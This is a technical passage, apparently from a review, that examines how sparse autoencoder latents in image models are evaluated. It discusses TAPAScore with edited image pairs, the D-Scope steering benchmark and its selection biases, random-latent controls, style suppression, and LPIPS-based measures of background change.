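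This method is suited to testing whether a latent tracks its concept, because the description comes from one set of images and the predictions are about another. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, the average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depended on what the squares showed. For a "water" latent, the language model scored 0.88, while the people in their user study averaged 0.63. Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across the dictionaries they tested.

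Shuffled captions control for the language model's guesses, but not for the SAE. In language models, an untrained SAE often doesn't score much lower than a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues used a similar score, in which a model predicts whether a latent is active on a piece of text. A trained SAE scored 0.90, and one whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points scored 0.88. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for SAEs on trained language models and on models with random weights.

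Tests against labels seem to distinguish a trained model from a random one better than automated interpretability scores do. *SAEBench* (2025) compared SAEs on a trained language model with SAEs on a randomly initialised one. Tests that used labels mostly showed a large advantage for the trained model, while automated interpretability scores showed a slight one. Part of the large advantage comes from the model rather than the SAEs, because even ordinary classifiers do worse on the activations of a random network. Still, a description that predicts a latent's activity may reflect regularities in the images or text more than anything the model has learned.

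### Concepts that occur together

A latent can beat all of these controls and still correspond to the wrong concept. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show a cow, and a latent for grass is active on 95 of those 100 and on 15 others. Its F1 for "cow" is 190/210, or 0.90. The match will hold on new photographs of cows on grass, because it isn't due to chance.

Klotz and colleagues found the latent that best matched "sports ball" on COCO. Its four top images all showed tennis, but only two clearly contained a ball. The latent seems to respond to tennis, and tennis photographs often contain balls.

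To separate such concepts, Klotz and colleagues made their two collections of synthetic image pairs with Flux2, a model that edits images:

- In synCUB, each pair shows the same bird before and after one attribute changes, for example from a solid to a spotted breast. Flux2 receives the original photograph and a second bird that has the new attribute, with instructions to keep the first bird's identity, pose and background.
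- In synCOCO, one kind of object disappears from a scene. They chose the kind with the fewest instances in the picture, or the largest if there was a tie. They did not add objects, because a car inserted where a table had stood would often look absurd.

For synCUB, Flux2 produced 3,063 pairs covering 43 attributes, and 2,933 remained after filtering. For synCOCO, only 2,534 of 9,000 remained. An automatic classifier passed 2,504 of the synCOCO pairs, but people then rejected 36% of those, mostly because part of the object was still there. People approved every pair in the final synCOCO.

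The pairs in synCUB are less certain, because people reviewed only those that the classifier had flagged. In a later blind check, reviewers rejected 10.7% of a sample of unflagged pairs, and Klotz and colleagues treat about 10% as the upper limit on the remaining error rate. The reviewers also rejected 20.7% of a sample of flagged pairs, whereas the original review had removed only about 8% of them. Unless the original reviewers were right to be more lenient, the true error rate is probably somewhat above 10%.

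### TAPAScore

The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) measures whether latents matched to an attribute switch on when it appears and off when it disappears. Matching comes first, on the original photographs. For each edited pair, let $I_{add}$ be the set of latents matched to the attribute that appears and $I_{rem}$ the set matched to the one that disappears. A set counts as active (1) if any of its latents is active, and otherwise as inactive (0). With z for the original image and $\hat{z}$ for the edited one:

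$$\delta_{add} = \max_{i \in I_{add}} \hat{z}_i - \max_{i \in I_{add}} z_i, \qquad \delta_{rem} = \max_{i \in I_{rem}} \hat{z}_i - \max_{i \in I_{rem}} z_i$$

Each δ is 1 if the set switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it doesn't change. Averaging over all pairs gives $\Delta_{add}$ and $\Delta_{rem}$, and:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{add} - \Delta_{rem}$$

Take ten pairs in which a solid breast becomes spotted. The latents for "spotted" switch on in six pairs, switch off in one and stay the same in three, so $\Delta_{add}$ = (6 − 1)/10 = 0.5. The latents for "solid" switch off in four pairs and stay the same in six, so $\Delta_{rem}$ = −0.4. The TAPAScore is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

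The highest possible score is 2 on synCUB but 1 on synCOCO, where $\Delta_{add}$ is set to 0 because nothing is added. Scores from the two collections are therefore not comparable.

The grass latent that matched "cow" well would score about 0 on this test, because the grass is still there when the cow is gone. A latent that is always active would also score 0, regardless of its F1, and so would one that activates at random.

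The score ignores how strongly a latent responds. If removing the cow lowers an activation from 8 to 0.1, the latent counts as unchanged. Larger sets also have fewer chances to switch on, because a set can't switch on in an image where one of its latents is already active. If three latents are each active on 30% of images for unrelated reasons, and independently of one another, at least one will already be active on about two thirds of images.

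A high score might also come from latents that react to any edit. Klotz and colleagues therefore measured how often the sets for untouched attributes switched on or off. The average was 0.12 on synCOCO and 0.21 on synCUB, which they consider low. But 0.21 means that about one in five sets changed although its attribute had not, so a small positive TAPAScore on synCUB is weak evidence that a set tracks its attribute. Some of these changes may be legitimate, since "yellow head" and "yellow crown" are separate attributes that can share a latent.

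### When better matches are worse detectors

The dictionary that best matches the labels does not always respond best to the edits. In tests of four types of SAE on CLIP's embeddings of birds, the match score and TAPAScore, which measures the response to edits, rose and fell together as the dictionary grew for BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. For TopK SAEs, the match score kept rising up to 2,048 latents, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. JumpReLU SAEs showed no such fall when sets of latents were used.

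On COCO, match scores grew with dictionary size for all four SAE types and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents. Beyond that, TAPAScore declined for every type except Matryoshka, though for JumpReLU the decline began only at 4,096. Across all the SAEs on synCOCO, the match score of the FBMP sets had almost no correlation with TAPAScore, and for single latents the correlation was negative. Choosing a dictionary by its agreement with the labels would therefore not have helped to find one that responds to the objects themselves.

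The result for birds may arise because the matched latents detect species rather than attributes. Most birds of one species share the same attributes, and a dictionary of 2,048 latents has room for one per species. A few species latents combined with "or" could then fit the labels for "spotted breast" very well. But those latents shouldn't switch on when Flux2 adds spots to a bird and keeps its identity. Klotz and colleagues don't test this explanation. One could test it by checking whether the matched latents also predict species.

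Their advice to use moderate dictionary sizes may not apply widely. With DINOv2 in place of CLIP, TAPAScore declined less, and Matryoshka SAEs had their best synCUB scores with the largest dictionaries. All the dictionaries, with at most 4,096 latents, were also small compared with those used to steer image generators. Each SAE took one vector per image from the end of a network as input, whereas the SAEs for steering work on patches in the middle of a generator.

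### What the edited images can't settle

Flux2 generates the edited images, and they don't look quite like photographs. A classifier trained on the original COCO images had an average F1 of 0.62 on originals but 0.37 on synthetic images, and for CUB the average fell from 0.42 to 0.28. Some of this drop comes from failed edits or unusual combinations of attributes, but a latent could also miss a spotted breast because Flux2 draws spots in an unfamiliar way, or respond to a trace of the editing. A sham edit, in which Flux2 redraws the bird with the same breast pattern, would help to measure this, because any latent that switched on or off would be reacting to the redrawing.

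The results also depend on the labels, because TAPAScore tests latents that were chosen using them. One of the top images for "striped breast" clearly showed stripes that the annotators had not marked. Such errors lower a good latent's measured precision, so a search can choose a worse latent instead. The SAE also has trouble with rare concepts. Very few of the birds have "purple underparts", and none of the four top images for that concept showed it.

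Korznikov and colleagues found the same weakness in artificial data with 3,200 known features, ranging from common to very rare. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones. A failed match for a rare concept may therefore mean that the dictionary has no latent for it, in which case better labels wouldn't help.

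### One latent for nudity

Xu and colleagues give a good example of held-out selection with a nudity latent in SANA-Sprint, which had an AUROC of 0.980 on 118 new images. They wrote prompts for 40 scenes, each in a nude and a clothed version, and generated every version twice. They used 20 scenes to choose the latent and the other 20, with differently worded prompts, to test it. The test set also included 40 difficult images without nudity, such as images of swimwear, sports clothing and bare limbs. People labelled the images by what they showed, since a generator doesn't always follow its prompt.

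Each image's score was the average of the latent's 16 strongest patch activations. The search found the same latent with 4 patches or all 1,024, and the result on the new images hardly changed.

The test set had 35 images with nudity and 83 without, which makes 2,905 pairs of one image from each group. An AUROC of 0.980 means that the latent ranked about 58 of these pairs in the wrong order. If a single latent chosen in advance were unrelated to nudity, its AUROC would be within about 0.06 of 0.5 most of the time, so chance is very unlikely to explain this result.

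The difficult images help test whether the latent merely responds to skin. The published figure combines them with the easier ones, but we can work out a lower limit for the difficult images alone. Even if all 58 mistakes were among their 35 × 40 = 1,400 pairs, the latent would have ranked about 96% of those pairs correctly.

Xu and colleagues don't report how well the best latent of an untrained SAE, whose dictionary is random, would do after the same search. The results for language models suggest that it could do much better than guessing. If it did, the trained SAE's latent would still detect nudity just as well, but there would be less evidence that training had isolated the concept.

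AUROC also depends only on how the latent's activations rank the images. A latent that was active on every image, and slightly more active on those with nudity, could have the same score. To claim that the latent is inactive when nudity is absent, we would have to choose an activation threshold on the first set of images and report precision and recall on the second.

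## Does steering with a latent make its concept appear?

A latent can detect red reliably even if adding its decoder direction doesn't change a picture's colour. To test whether the latent produces red, we have to add the direction while a model generates an image and look at the result. Xu and colleagues did this for 100 concepts with *D-Scope*.

### Steering inside a mask

Suppose the prompt describes a woman in a green dress, and the target phrase is "red dress". The test goes like this:

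1. Generate the source image from the prompt and a fixed starting noise.
2. Outline the dress with the segmentation model SAM 3, and mark the patches inside the outline. These patches are the mask.
3. Retrieve one latent for "red dress", by direct or contrastive retrieval.
4. Generate the image again with the same prompt, noise and settings, but add the latent's decoder direction to the internal state of every masked patch at every denoising step.
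5. Repeat step 4 at ten steering strengths from 0.05 to 1.5, seven of them no higher than 0.5.

At denoising step t, the internal state h of patch p becomes:

$$h'_{t,p} = h_{t,p} + M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat{u}$$

$M_p$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it, û is the decoder direction scaled to length 1, and ρ is the steering strength. R(t) is the root-mean-square length of the internal states at that step, taken over all patches of 200 unsteered images. If R(t) is 50, a strength of 0.3 adds a vector of length 15 to each masked patch, and a strength of 1.5 adds one of length 75, which is longer than the typical state.

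SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt generate an image in a single step in this benchmark, so the addition happens only once. Xu and colleagues also steer SANA, SANA-Sprint's slower teacher model, where the addition happens at every step. For SANA, they reuse SANA-Sprint's dictionaries and retrieved latents.

### The target gain

The score is the rise in similarity between the dress and the phrase, measured with SigLIP 2. Xu and colleagues draw a rectangle around the mask and enlarge it on each side by 15% of its width or height. They then crop the source image $I^{(0)}$ and the steered image I to this same rectangle. With C for the crop, q for the target phrase and S for cosine similarity, the target gain is:

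$$\Delta_{target}(I) = S(C(I), q) - S(C(I^{(0)}), q)$$

If the source crop has a similarity of 0.094 to "red dress" and the steered crop has 0.123, the gain is 0.029. The published gains are given in units of 0.001, so this one would appear as 29.

The enlarged crop contains much besides the dress. If the original rectangle is 200 pixels wide and 400 high, the crop is 260 by 520, and about 41% of the crop lies outside the rectangle unless the edge of the image cuts it off. If the wall behind the dress turned red, the score could therefore rise, even though steering acts directly only on patches inside the mask.

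"Red dress" names an object as well as a colour, so a latent that gave the dress a clearer waist and hem might raise the image's similarity to the phrase without making the dress any redder. We could check for this by computing the gain in similarity to "dress" alone. If similarity to "red dress" rises by 0.029 and similarity to "dress" rises by 0.020, most of the gain probably has little to do with red.

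### A thousand cases and two references

The benchmark has 20 target concepts in each of five categories: colour, material, texture or pattern, local appearance (such as straight or curly hair), and local state or geometry (such as a closed or open umbrella). Each concept has ten source prompts, for a total of 1,000 cases. Five of the prompts don't specify the attribute, as in "a woman in a dress", and five specify a competing one, as in "a woman in a green dress". With three random seeds and ten steering strengths, each combination of dictionary and retrieval rule requires up to 30,000 steered images per generator.

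A gain of 0.029 has no obvious meaning by itself, so Xu and colleagues provide two references. Both use a target prompt that describes the finished picture, which the latent search never sees:

- Oracle Prompt generates an image from the target prompt, with the same noise as the source image.
- Oracle Dense takes the average internal state over the target region in that image and subtracts the corresponding average in the source image. It then steers with the difference, using the same mask and the same ten strengths as for the latents.

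Oracle Dense is the closer comparison because it differs from a latent only in its direction. The table below gives the average target gains, multiplied by 1,000. The dictionary averages cover 15 dictionaries per generator.

| Method | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle Prompt | 37.9 | 36.4 | 39.3 |
| Oracle Dense | 38.8 | 29.0 | 34.8 |
| Best dictionary, contrastive retrieval | 33.4 | 22.6 | 30.0 |
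| Average dictionary, contrastive retrieval | 30.6 | 19.9 | 28.4 |
| Average dictionary, direct retrieval | 21.8 | 17.9 | 19.8 |

Every combination of dictionary, retrieval rule and generator had a positive average gain, from 13.8 to 33.4. The best dictionaries reached 86%, 78% and 86% of Oracle Dense's gain on the three generators. This is impressive for a single latent that the search found from a phrase. These percentages compare average gains, so they don't show how many of the dresses turned red. The same average could come from large changes in some pictures and none in others.

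The percentages also depend on the reference. On Nitro-1-PixArt, Oracle Dense is much weaker than Oracle Prompt, so the best dictionary reaches 78% of Oracle Dense's performance but only 62% of Oracle Prompt's. On SANA-Sprint, Oracle Dense does slightly better than Oracle Prompt, even though its direction comes from the picture that Oracle Prompt generated. One likely reason is that Oracle Dense has ten tries at each case and Oracle Prompt has one.

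Contrastive retrieval had a higher average gain than direct retrieval in all 45 comparisons. The advantage was 40% on SANA-Sprint and 44% on SANA, but only 11% on Nitro-1-PixArt. Bias in the encoder, SigLIP 2, probably doesn't explain the advantage. The target gain uses the full phrase, the same phrase direct retrieval matches, so a bias should help direct retrieval if it helps either method.

Colours and textures were easier to change than local state or geometry. The mask may be partly responsible, because it keeps the shape of the object in the source image. A latent for "open umbrella" can act only on the patches that the closed umbrella covers, and most of an open umbrella would lie outside them. Some of these failures may therefore be due more to the test than to the latents.

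### One encoder with three jobs

*D-Scope* uses SigLIP 2 to retrieve the latent, score the steered images and select the strength to report, so a bias in SigLIP 2, such as one towards shiny cloth, could affect all three stages.

Research on choosing the best of many generated images gives an idea of how much selection can matter. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025), the image generator FLUX.1-dev produced roughly a hundred images for each prompt, and a scoring model selected one. The scoring models included CLIPScore, which measures how well an image fits its prompt, and ImageReward, which is trained on human preferences. A language model that took no part in the selection also graded the results from 0 to 100.

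| Images selected by | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Independent grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| CLIPScore | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |

ImageReward's score rose by 0.61 when ImageReward selected the images, but by 0.25 when CLIPScore did. CLIPScore rose by 0.11 with its own selection and by 0.03 with ImageReward's. The independent grades show that the images did improve, but a large part of each rise appeared only when the same model both selected and scored the images. The effect is probably smaller in *D-Scope*, which chooses among ten similar images instead of a hundred different ones. However, *D-Scope* also uses the encoder to choose the latent, which could make the effect larger.

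*Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong when the same model is used to select and evaluate images. For the prompt "a plate without a banana but with two apples", ImageReward selected an image containing a banana, then scored it far higher than the images other models had selected. The paper recommends using different models for selection and evaluation, and looking at a sample of the images.

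For *D-Scope*, this would mean using SigLIP 2 to choose the latent and the steering strength, then scoring the image with something else. If the gain remained, we could rule out a quirk peculiar to SigLIP 2 as its cause. CLIP would be a convenient second encoder, but it was also trained on captioned images and may share some of SigLIP 2's biases. For a colour such as red, we could do without an encoder and count the pixels of that hue inside the mask before and after steering. For an umbrella, we could ask a vision-language model whether it is open. We would still need to ask people whether they see the change.

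### The best of ten tries

For each case and seed, Xu and colleagues report only the strength with the highest target gain. This raises the average gain even if the latent is unrelated to the target. Any disturbance of the dress moves its similarity to "red dress" slightly up or down, and the highest of ten such changes will usually be positive.

Suppose the ten changes are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, and any two of them have correlation r. The expected value of the highest is then:

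$$E[\max] \approx 1.54\,\sigma\sqrt{1-r}$$

If σ is 0.01 and the changes are independent, a useless latent will gain about 0.015 on average, which is above the lowest published figure of 0.0138. The gain falls to 0.011 with a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.005 with 0.9. Images steered at 0.15 and 0.20 probably look much alike, so the correlation between neighbouring strengths is likely to be high. But Xu and colleagues don't report σ or the correlation, so we can't work out the size of the bias from the published averages.

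Having many cases doesn't correct the bias, which raises the average in every case. The steered averages vary little between seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0008, but they can still be too high.

The bias may also differ between methods. A latent that changes the picture a lot will have more varied scores across the ten strengths than one that hardly changes it, so chance will inflate its highest score more. So although the comparison between contrastive and direct retrieval is more reliable than the absolute gains, it may still be biased.

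Reporting the result at the best strength makes sense for an editing tool, because someone who wants a red dress can try several strengths and keep the best picture. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) reports a similar maximum for language-model latents and calls it the "attainable" score. Such a maximum is less suitable as evidence that a latent corresponds to a concept, since even a poor latent has an attainable score above zero.

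Fixing the strength in advance would rule out this kind of luck. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) does this with language models, using one strength for 300 randomly sampled latents per SAE. But a latent may work only at a strength nobody tried. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) found that most of the SAE latents it tested in an image generator had no visible effect until the strength setting reached 500 to 1,000, while the best setting for the model's own channels was 50.

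One way to reduce the bias while still trying many strengths is to choose a single strength for all cases. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this on a language-model benchmark, reporting the strength with the best average over all concepts. Averaging over 1,000 independent cases would shrink random errors by a factor of about 32, so choosing the best strength would inflate the result only slightly.

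If latents need different strengths, we can generate more outputs at each strength. *D-Scope* uses one image per strength, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) chooses each latent's strength using 20 responses per strength. Using 20 outputs instead of one reduces random error by a factor of about 4.5.

The cleanest solution is to choose the strength on some outputs and report the score on others. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) calls the result a "fair" score and contrasts it with an "oracle" score, which uses a strength chosen on the test data. Fair scores can be unstable when there is little data to divide. When ten instructions were split in half, the score could range from 0.831 to 0.906 depending on the split.

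Xu and colleagues could calculate fair scores without generating new images. The latent for each case is the same in all three seeds, so they could choose its strength on two seeds and report the gain on the third. They could repeat this with each seed held out in turn to use all the data.

### What would random latents do?

The main table in *D-Scope* compares steering with retrieved latents to no intervention and to the two oracles, but it has no row for random latents. So we can't tell how much of the gain depends on finding the right latent.

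Results from the weakest dictionaries suggest that this matters. Nitro-1-PixArt's dictionary has only 373 searchable latents, so it probably lacked a good match for many of the 100 concepts. Yet its average gain was 14.1 with direct retrieval and 16.2 with contrastive retrieval, and the latter is 72% of the best dictionary's 22.6. Having more latents did not reliably help. With contrastive retrieval, a dictionary with 1,567 searchable latents gained 22.6, and one with 18,189 gained 18.5. Perhaps a few hundred latents are enough to cover most colours and textures, or perhaps almost any push inside the mask produces a substantial gain once we keep the best of ten.

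Different random controls would separate these possibilities:

| Steer towards "red dress" with | If the retrieved latent does clearly better, this rules out |
|---|---|
| A random direction | That any push of the same size would do |
| A random latent from the same dictionary | That any learned direction would do |
| The latent retrieved for "blue dress" | That any strong colour would do |

Each control needs the same mask, the same ten strengths and the same selection of the best result as the latent, so that it has the same chance of succeeding by luck. Random directions are useful controls because training doesn't always move a latent's direction very far. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that the decoder directions of one SAE were still close to their random starting points after its reconstruction had mostly stopped improving.

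The controls would also change how we read the percentages. If random latents have an average gain of B, we should subtract B from both the retrieved latent's gain G and Oracle Dense's gain D:

$$\text{Share} = \frac{G - B}{D - B}$$

For the best SANA-Sprint dictionary, G is 33.4 and D is 38.8. If B were 5, the share would be 84%, close to the published 86%. If B were 15, it would be 77%. The share would fall more for weaker dictionaries, and with B at 15, it would be zero for a dictionary with a gain of 15.

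We should compare a retrieved latent with many random latents rather than one, because some random latents will steer well. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) showed this in language models in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*. They ranked latents by statistics of their activations, steered with the top 100, and replaced the lower half of that set with 50 latents drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150. In 32 repetitions, some of the partly random sets steered better than the original. They attribute this to concepts being split across several latents, some of which rank low but still steer well. If a retrieved latent steers better than all of 99 random latents on new images, luck is an unlikely explanation.

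*One-Step is Enough* (2024) shows how changing the activations of an effectively random sample of latents in an image generator affects its pictures. It gives example images without scores, so we can't get a value for B from it.

### Removing a style with the right and the wrong latent

In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues did include a control that used the wrong latent. They tried to remove ten artistic styles, such as Van Gogh, mosaic and watercolour, from images generated by SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. For each style, they chose the latent whose share of the total activation was highest on that style compared with the other nine.

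Instead of adding a direction of fixed length, they rescaled the latent's activation z on each patch:

$$z' = \begin{cases} \beta z & \text{if } z > \kappa \\ z & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold κ is the latent's average activation over all ten styles, and β is minus its average on the target style. Suppose a latent averages 2 on Van Gogh images and 0.1 on each of the other styles. Then κ is 0.29 and β is −2. If a patch has an activation of 3, the activation changes to −6, and the patch's internal state moves nine units against the decoder direction. A patch with an activation of 0.2 stays as it is.

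Xu and colleagues trained a style classifier for each generator, because an existing one classified fewer than 10% of the images correctly. They kept only styles that the new classifiers recognised reliably. The suppression score is the share of images in the target style that the classifier no longer assigns to that style. This avoids the circularity of the steering benchmark, because the latent is selected using the SAE's activations but a different network classifies the resulting images. The control applies to the Van Gogh images the complete rule for another style, such as the mosaic latent with its own threshold and multiplier.

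For each generator, they report the dictionary with the most suppression among those that kept average accuracy on the other styles and on objects at 90% or more:

| | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression with the style's own latent | 53.8% | 44.0% |
| Suppression with another style's latent | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Accuracy on the other nine styles | 96.4% | 94.9% |
| Accuracy on objects in plain images | 92.5% | 97.0% |

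The figures for the wrong latent match the classifiers' error rates on unmodified images, so steering with it had essentially no effect. The difference between the right and wrong latents is far too large to be due to chance.

However, the threshold makes this control easy to pass. The mosaic latent is probably below its threshold on nearly every patch of a Van Gogh image, so the rule would change almost nothing. The control therefore shows that the latents distinguish the styles, but not that an equally large change in another direction would leave the style intact. To test that, we could keep the Van Gogh latent's threshold and replace only its decoder direction with another latent's, at the same length. The threshold may also partly explain the high accuracy on other styles and objects. On SANA-Sprint, object accuracy was exactly 92.5% for all ten latents, as we would expect if steering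 rarely changed the plain images.

The control is more informative for dictionaries that Xu and colleagues did not select. One SANA-Sprint dictionary had a suppression score of 89.0%, but the wrong latents scored 49.5% and accuracy on the other styles fell to 52.6%. Steering with it damaged images indiscriminately, but its suppression score alone would have made it look like one of the best dictionaries.

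The selected figures are also somewhat inflated because, as Xu and colleagues say, they chose the dictionaries on the same data they report. The other dictionaries that met the 90% requirement suppressed 19.5–38.0% on SANA-Sprint and 4.0–41.5% on Nitro-1-PixArt. Some of these differences may come from the multiplier β, which is an average activation and so depends on the scale of the SAE's input. Dictionaries with LayerNorm inputs receive vectors about 34 times as long as those with RMS-scaled inputs. They had higher suppression in all six comparisons, which may simply be due to stronger steering.

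The averages also hide large differences between styles:

| Style | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 100% | 52.5% |
| Mosaic | 100% | 32.5% |
| Pencil drawing | 100% | 87.5% |
| Neon lines | 2.5% | 90.0% |
| Pop art | 5.0% | 92.5% |
| Red-blue ink | 5.0% | 0% |

On SANA-Sprint, suppression was complete for three styles and between 67.5% and 75% for three more, but at most 12.5% for the remaining four. The average of 53.8% doesn't describe any of the styles well, so someone claiming that a particular latent controls the neon style needs the result for that latent.

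Even if subtracting a latent's direction from the model's internal state completely removes a concept, adding the direction may not produce it. For example, subtracting the Van Gogh latent's direction might remove his brushwork by disrupting something the style depends on, even though adding it to an ordinary picture wouldn't create any brushwork. To test this, we could add the direction while the model generates plain photographs of cats, do the same with the mosaic latent's direction at the same strength, and count how many images the style classifier labels as Van Gogh in each case.

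## What else in the image changes?

A high target gain means that the dress now fits the phrase "red dress" better, but the rest of the picture may have changed too. On SANA-Sprint, Oracle Prompt, which regenerates the picture from a target prompt, and Oracle Dense, which steers only the target region, had almost equal gains. But by Xu and colleagues' measure, Oracle Prompt changed the area outside the target 2.7 times as much as Oracle Dense did. A new prompt affects every patch of the image, even with the same starting noise, so the woman in the red dress may have a different face and stand in a different room.

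The practice of scoring the edit and the background separately comes from image editing. PIE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark by Ju and colleagues, has masks that mark the part of each picture to edit, and Xu and colleagues followed its example. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the masks in *One Evaluation Is Enough* to test a fast editing method. They explain that one score for the whole picture isn't enough, because the picture can become more similar to the target text while parts that should have stayed the same are changing.

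### How LPIPS compares two images

Xu and colleagues measure the change outside the target with LPIPS, which Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced in 2018. They compute it with AlexNet, an early image classifier, in five steps:

1. Run both images through the network and record the responses at several layers. Each layer has a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at each position.
2. Scale each list to length 1.
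3. Subtract one image's list from the other's at the same position, and square the differences.
4. Multiply each squared difference by a fixed weight and add them up, which gives one distance per position.
5. Average the distances over each layer's grid, then add the layers together.

If $\hat{y}$ and $\hat{y}^{0}$ are the scaled responses to the two images, the distance is:

$$d(I, I^{(0)}) = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \sum_{c} w_{lc}\,\big(\hat{y}_{lhwc} - \hat{y}^{0}_{lhwc}\big)^2$$

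Here l is the layer, h and w give the position on its $H_l$ by $W_l$ grid, and c is the place in the list. LPIPS uses weights $w_{lc}$ fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike.

Suppose a position has the responses (3, 4) in one image and (4, 3) in the other. Scaling them to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and both squared differences are 0.04. With weights of 0.5 and 1, the distance at this position is 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06. If the responses had changed from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the distance would be zero, because scaling removes a change that multiplies every response by the same factor.

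### Leaving out the target region

LPIPS over the whole picture would penalise the dress for turning red. Xu and colleagues therefore use a version that keeps a separate distance D(p) for every pixel p, obtained by enlarging each layer's grid to the size of the image. They widen the mask by 12 pixels and average the distances over the set Ω of pixels outside it:

$$\text{LPIPS-out} = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{p \in \Omega} D(p)$$

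In the example below, each cell is 12 pixels wide and the dress fills only the centre cell, shown in bold. Each number is the average distance in its cell.

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.4 | **0.9** | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Widening the mask by one cell in every direction removes the nine central cells. The values in the remaining 16 cells add up to 0.8, so LPIPS-out is 0.8/16, or 0.05. Without the widening, LPIPS-out would be 3.5/24, or about 0.15, mostly because of the cells that touch the dress.

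Those cells can have high distances even if none of their pixels changed, because each response of the network depends on an area around its position. In AlexNet's fifth layer, that area is 163 pixels wide. If the comparison uses the images at their full width of 1,024 pixels, a response centred 80 pixels from the dress can still change when the dress turns red. Widening the mask by 12 pixels removes only part of this effect, so even an edit that leaves the background untouched will usually have an LPIPS-out slightly above zero.

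We could measure this effect by cutting out the steered dress and pasting it into the source image. This composite keeps the original background, so its LPIPS-out comes entirely from the dress. Subtracting that value from the published figure would give a better estimate of how much the background changed.

### How much steering changed the background

Steering adds the latent's direction only to patches inside the mask, but the background can still change. The later layers of the generator pass information between patches, so changing the dress also affects the patches around it. The table shows the average LPIPS-out, multiplied by 1,000. The dictionary rows are averages over Xu and colleagues' 15 dictionaries.

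| Method | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Oracle Prompt | 392.8 | 289.6 | 421.1 |
| Oracle Dense | 147.4 | 59.5 | 219.2 |
| Average dictionary, direct retrieval | 160.9 | 57.6 | 221.7 |
| Average dictionary, contrastive retrieval | 160.1 | 52.2 | 238.5 |
| Dictionaries where contrastive retrieval had the lower LPIPS-out | 8 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

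Contrastive retrieval had the higher target gain in every comparison, but it didn't consistently preserve the background better. On SANA-Sprint it made almost no difference to average LPIPS-out, lowering it for all five TopK dictionaries but for only three of the other ten. Average LPIPS-out was 9% lower with contrastive retrieval on Nitro-1-PixArt and 8% higher on SANA.

SANA and SANA-Sprint use the same dictionaries and retrieved latents. With one of the TopK dictionaries and contrastive retrieval, LPIPS-out was 157.3 on SANA-Sprint and 234.5 on SANA, even though the target gain was slightly lower on SANA. So how much the background changes depends on the generator as well as the latent. SANA adds the direction at every denoising step, which probably gives the change more chances to spread.

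Xu and colleagues suggest that retrieval doesn't reliably improve preservation because it chooses a latent by the images that activate it, while the effect on the background depends on the latent's decoder direction. This is plausible, but reporting each case at the strength with the highest target gain could also contribute. If contrastive retrieval tends to find latents whose target gain keeps rising at higher strengths, it will have a higher LPIPS-out even if its latents don't change the background more at any given strength.

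The latents compare less favourably with Oracle Dense when background changes are also considered. The best SANA-Sprint dictionary reached 86% of Oracle Dense's target gain but changed the background more, with an LPIPS-out of 165.6, which was 12% higher. Another dictionary, used with direct retrieval, had the same LPIPS-out as Oracle Dense, 147.4, but its target gain was 15.2, compared with 38.8 for Oracle Dense. On Nitro-1-PixArt, the latents changed the background less than Oracle Dense but also had lower gains.

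### What LPIPS-out misses

The "no intervention" row has a perfect LPIPS-out of zero because nothing changed, and a latent with no effect on the generator would score the same. A low LPIPS-out is therefore evidence of a clean edit only if the target gain is clearly positive.

LPIPS-out also ignores everything inside the mask. Suppose steering turns a green dress red and shortens its sleeves. The lost fabric was inside the original outline, so LPIPS-out doesn't count it, and the picture may fit "red dress" just as well with shorter sleeves. We could detect the change by outlining the dress again in the steered image and comparing the two outlines. If the original covered 50,000 pixels and the new one covers 42,000 of the same pixels and no others, their overlap is 84%.

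The opposite error occurs when the wanted change extends beyond the mask. If an edit opens a closed umbrella, most of the new fabric lies outside the original outline, so LPIPS-out would be high even though the edit succeeded. When an edit changes an object's shape, the mask should cover the object as it appears both before and after the edit.

Averaging over the background creates another problem, because large areas outweigh small but important ones. If the woman's face takes up 1% of the area outside her dress and changes completely, with an average distance of 0.6, it adds 0.006 to LPIPS-out. If foliage takes up half of the area and moves by a few pixels, with an average distance of 0.1, it adds 0.05. That is about eight times as much, though most people would care far more about the face. If the benchmark contains people, we should report the distance for faces separately.

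### Pixel errors and structural similarity

Other studies measure the background with simpler formulas. Jiang and colleagues report four scores for it: mean squared error (MSE), PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. MSE is the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values. With values from 0 to 1, PSNR is the same error on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{PSNR} = -10 \log_{10}(\text{MSE})$$

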